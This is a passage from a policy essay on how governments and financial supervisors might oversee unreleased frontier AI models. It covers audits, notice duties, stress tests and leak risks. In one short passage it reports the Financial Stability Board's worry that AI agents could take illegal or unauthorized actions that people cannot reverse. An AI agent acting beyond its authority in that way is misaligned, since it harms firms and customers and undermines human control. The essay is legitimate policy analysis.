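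The paper suggests that a model's function could trigger the legal duties, for example if the model does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would find this hard to verify. A threshold based on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to check but might be a poor guide to risk. For markets, a test based on function still seems better, because a model might need very little computing power to find one serious flaw in a payment program.

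### Washington in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on unreleased models, so federal policy rests mostly on an executive order. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

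The administration then wrote a framework for the reviews. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that an official had described it as final, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the White House had not published it. Two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced the text, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the Bank of England and the ECB because, if developers can't show a model to British or European testers, supervisors there will depend on what the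 US government chooses to tell them.

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A voluntary review can work like a license if developers don't dare ignore it. But a review that takes place before public release may never happen for a model the developer doesn't intend to release.

In early December, the White House's SI Force gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is the closest the federal government has come to requiring outside audits. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy, so it matters who sees the results.

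The bills in Congress have become stricter during the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft in September would have given developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

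By December 4 there were three serious proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before any release, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

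The power to block a release would do little to prevent insider trading and could make it worse, because the people who know what a blocked model can do would keep their advantage for longer. A decision to block a model could also move share prices, so whichever bill Congress takes up should require the new regulator to announce such decisions when the stock market is closed. The Commerce Department doesn't supervise banks or trading, so the bill should also specify when the department's new regulator must inform the agencies that do.

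### The work of international financial bodies

Financial regulators have mostly looked at companies that use AI. On June 10, 2026, the Financial Stability Board proposed "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, including agents, which act with little human direction. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the board was worried about agents taking illegal or unauthorized actions that people could not reverse in time. The board suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to them. The practices are not binding, and the board took comments until July 22.

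The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. It describes how brokers, asset managers and exchanges use AI for tasks such as research, trading and advice, and warns about misuse, poor data and dependence on a few technology suppliers.

This work is useful if a bank or a fund gives a developer's model control of an account. It is much less useful for a model that no financial firm can use, because the people who know about that model don't work for the firms that receive the guidance. The board came closer to addressing such models in its August letter to the G20, which asked governments to support safe release.

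### Five proposals

Mandatory outside audits have the widest support. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate to require independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now" after the November report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their own models. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development.

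Kelly's idea has a precedent in finance, since examiners already work inside large US banks. But California and New York both considered audits and then dropped them. California's draft would have required them from 2030, to give a new profession time to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit in New York's earlier text, but the Wiley summary of the final law does not mention one. The current campaign for audits is about catastrophic risk, so to help with markets, an auditor would also have to test skills such as attacking payment software and check the developer's list of who knows the results.

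A duty to notify financial authorities has no prominent backer, so the details here are only a suggestion. A developer would have 72 hours to give notice once it had good reason to believe that an unreleased model could do any of the following:

- disrupt several financial firms at once;
- weaken a method that protects payments or records of ownership;
- trade far better than any public model.

The notice would go to one named office in each jurisdiction, such as the US Treasury, the Bank of England or the ECB. It would describe the danger, the products affected and how many people know about it, but not the method of attack. Developers should not have to give notice of a capability that would only lower some companies' share prices, because doing so would create new insiders for no benefit.

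New York could try a version of this without waiting for Congress. Its new office is allowed to share developers' summaries on internal use with other government bodies and to make rules requiring further reports. Those rules would have to fit the purpose of the RAISE Act, whose definition of catastrophe leaves out most market losses. In California, SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries.

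Supervisors could add AI to their stress tests, in which banks calculate how they would cope with an imagined crisis. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests in January 2026. In 2024 the ECB ran a related exercise, asking 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had corrupted their main databases.

A useful scenario would combine an attack with a fall in prices. Suppose a bank has $20 billion in cash. In a market crash, its customers and trading partners demand $14 billion. In an attack that disrupts payments, $9 billion that the bank was expecting doesn't arrive. The bank would pass a test of either event alone, but if both happened in the same week, it would be $3 billion short. Supervisors don't need access to an unreleased model to run this exercise, so they could start at once.

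Treating developers as critical suppliers would give financial supervisors direct power over them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets authorities inspect technology companies that the financial sector depends on. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a similar regime. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet used it and called for major AI and cloud suppliers to be designated by the end of the year. In the United States, a 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

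These rules are suited to the risk that a bank will lose a model it relies on, as when export controls made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5. They are less suited to hidden capabilities, because they cover the services a supplier sells to financial firms, and an unreleased model isn't one. British rules come closest to covering hidden capabilities, because a designated supplier has to tell regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told. That surely includes a model that can break into banks, but the government should say so in guidance before a developer has to decide whether to report one.

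Limits on trading by developers also lack a prominent backer. American regulators could already see much of a developer's trading. A company that trades $20 million of US shares in a day has to register with the SEC as a large trader, and the CFTC collects daily reports on large futures positions. Neither agency would know which model had chosen the trades. The SEC could probably require listed developers to disclose more about their trading, but a ban would need an act of Congress, as the Volcker Rule did.

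### Objections

Audits would cost the companies in question relatively little. If an audit took 20 specialists a year at $500,000 each, the bill would be $10 million. That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, but 2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. New York will also charge large developers for the running costs of its new office. Delay is a more serious problem, since a rival may catch up while a developer spends a month waiting for an auditor. An auditor who works alongside the developer's own testers from the start would reduce the delay but find it harder to stay independent.

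Delay could also harm banks if it kept defenders from using a model to find flaws. In the middle scenario of the payment-software example, each month carries a 5% chance of an attack that would cost $1.5 billion. If the repair took five months instead of four, the expected loss would rise by about $61 million. This is a good reason to let a small security team use the model under close monitoring while the audit continues, but a weaker reason to let the whole company use it. An outsider could do a short initial check during a pause like the 24 hours that Anthropic set aside for testing Mythos Preview.

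The risk of leaks is harder to address. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has 15 members. Assuming, as before, that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance each week of leaking it or trading on it, the chance of a breach over 12 weeks would be about 16% if only the members knew, and 86% if each told ten staff. Officials who learn of a danger naturally want advice, so it is unrealistic to expect them to tell nobody. It would be safer for one office to receive the first notice and bring in others only when they have something to do, such as preparing emergency loans. Officials should also report their own trades to someone outside the agency.

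Financial supervisors are not experts in AI, and they compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. The US regulators that paused bank examinations because of Mythos were already short of people who understood it. But supervisors can use an AI institute's technical tests instead of repeating them. If the institute establishes that a model can break into a program, a central bank can work out which payments would stop. The British government has both kinds of expertise, and its institute's findings on GPT-5.5 and Mythos were the sort of evidence a central bank could use. Joint teams would still need to agree on how to share secrets, preferably before the next emergency.

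Developers could also move abroad, but some rules would still apply to them. The EU's rules cover any company that offers a model there, wherever its offices are. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Anthropic would remain subject to SEC rules as long as its shares trade on Nasdaq.

Purely internal use is easier to move abroad, because a developer could run a secret model in an overseas data center and sell only its results. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might never show their internal models to Western auditors. National rules therefore can't guarantee that supervisors will learn of every dangerous capability. Banks' recovery plans would still help, whichever country an attack came from.
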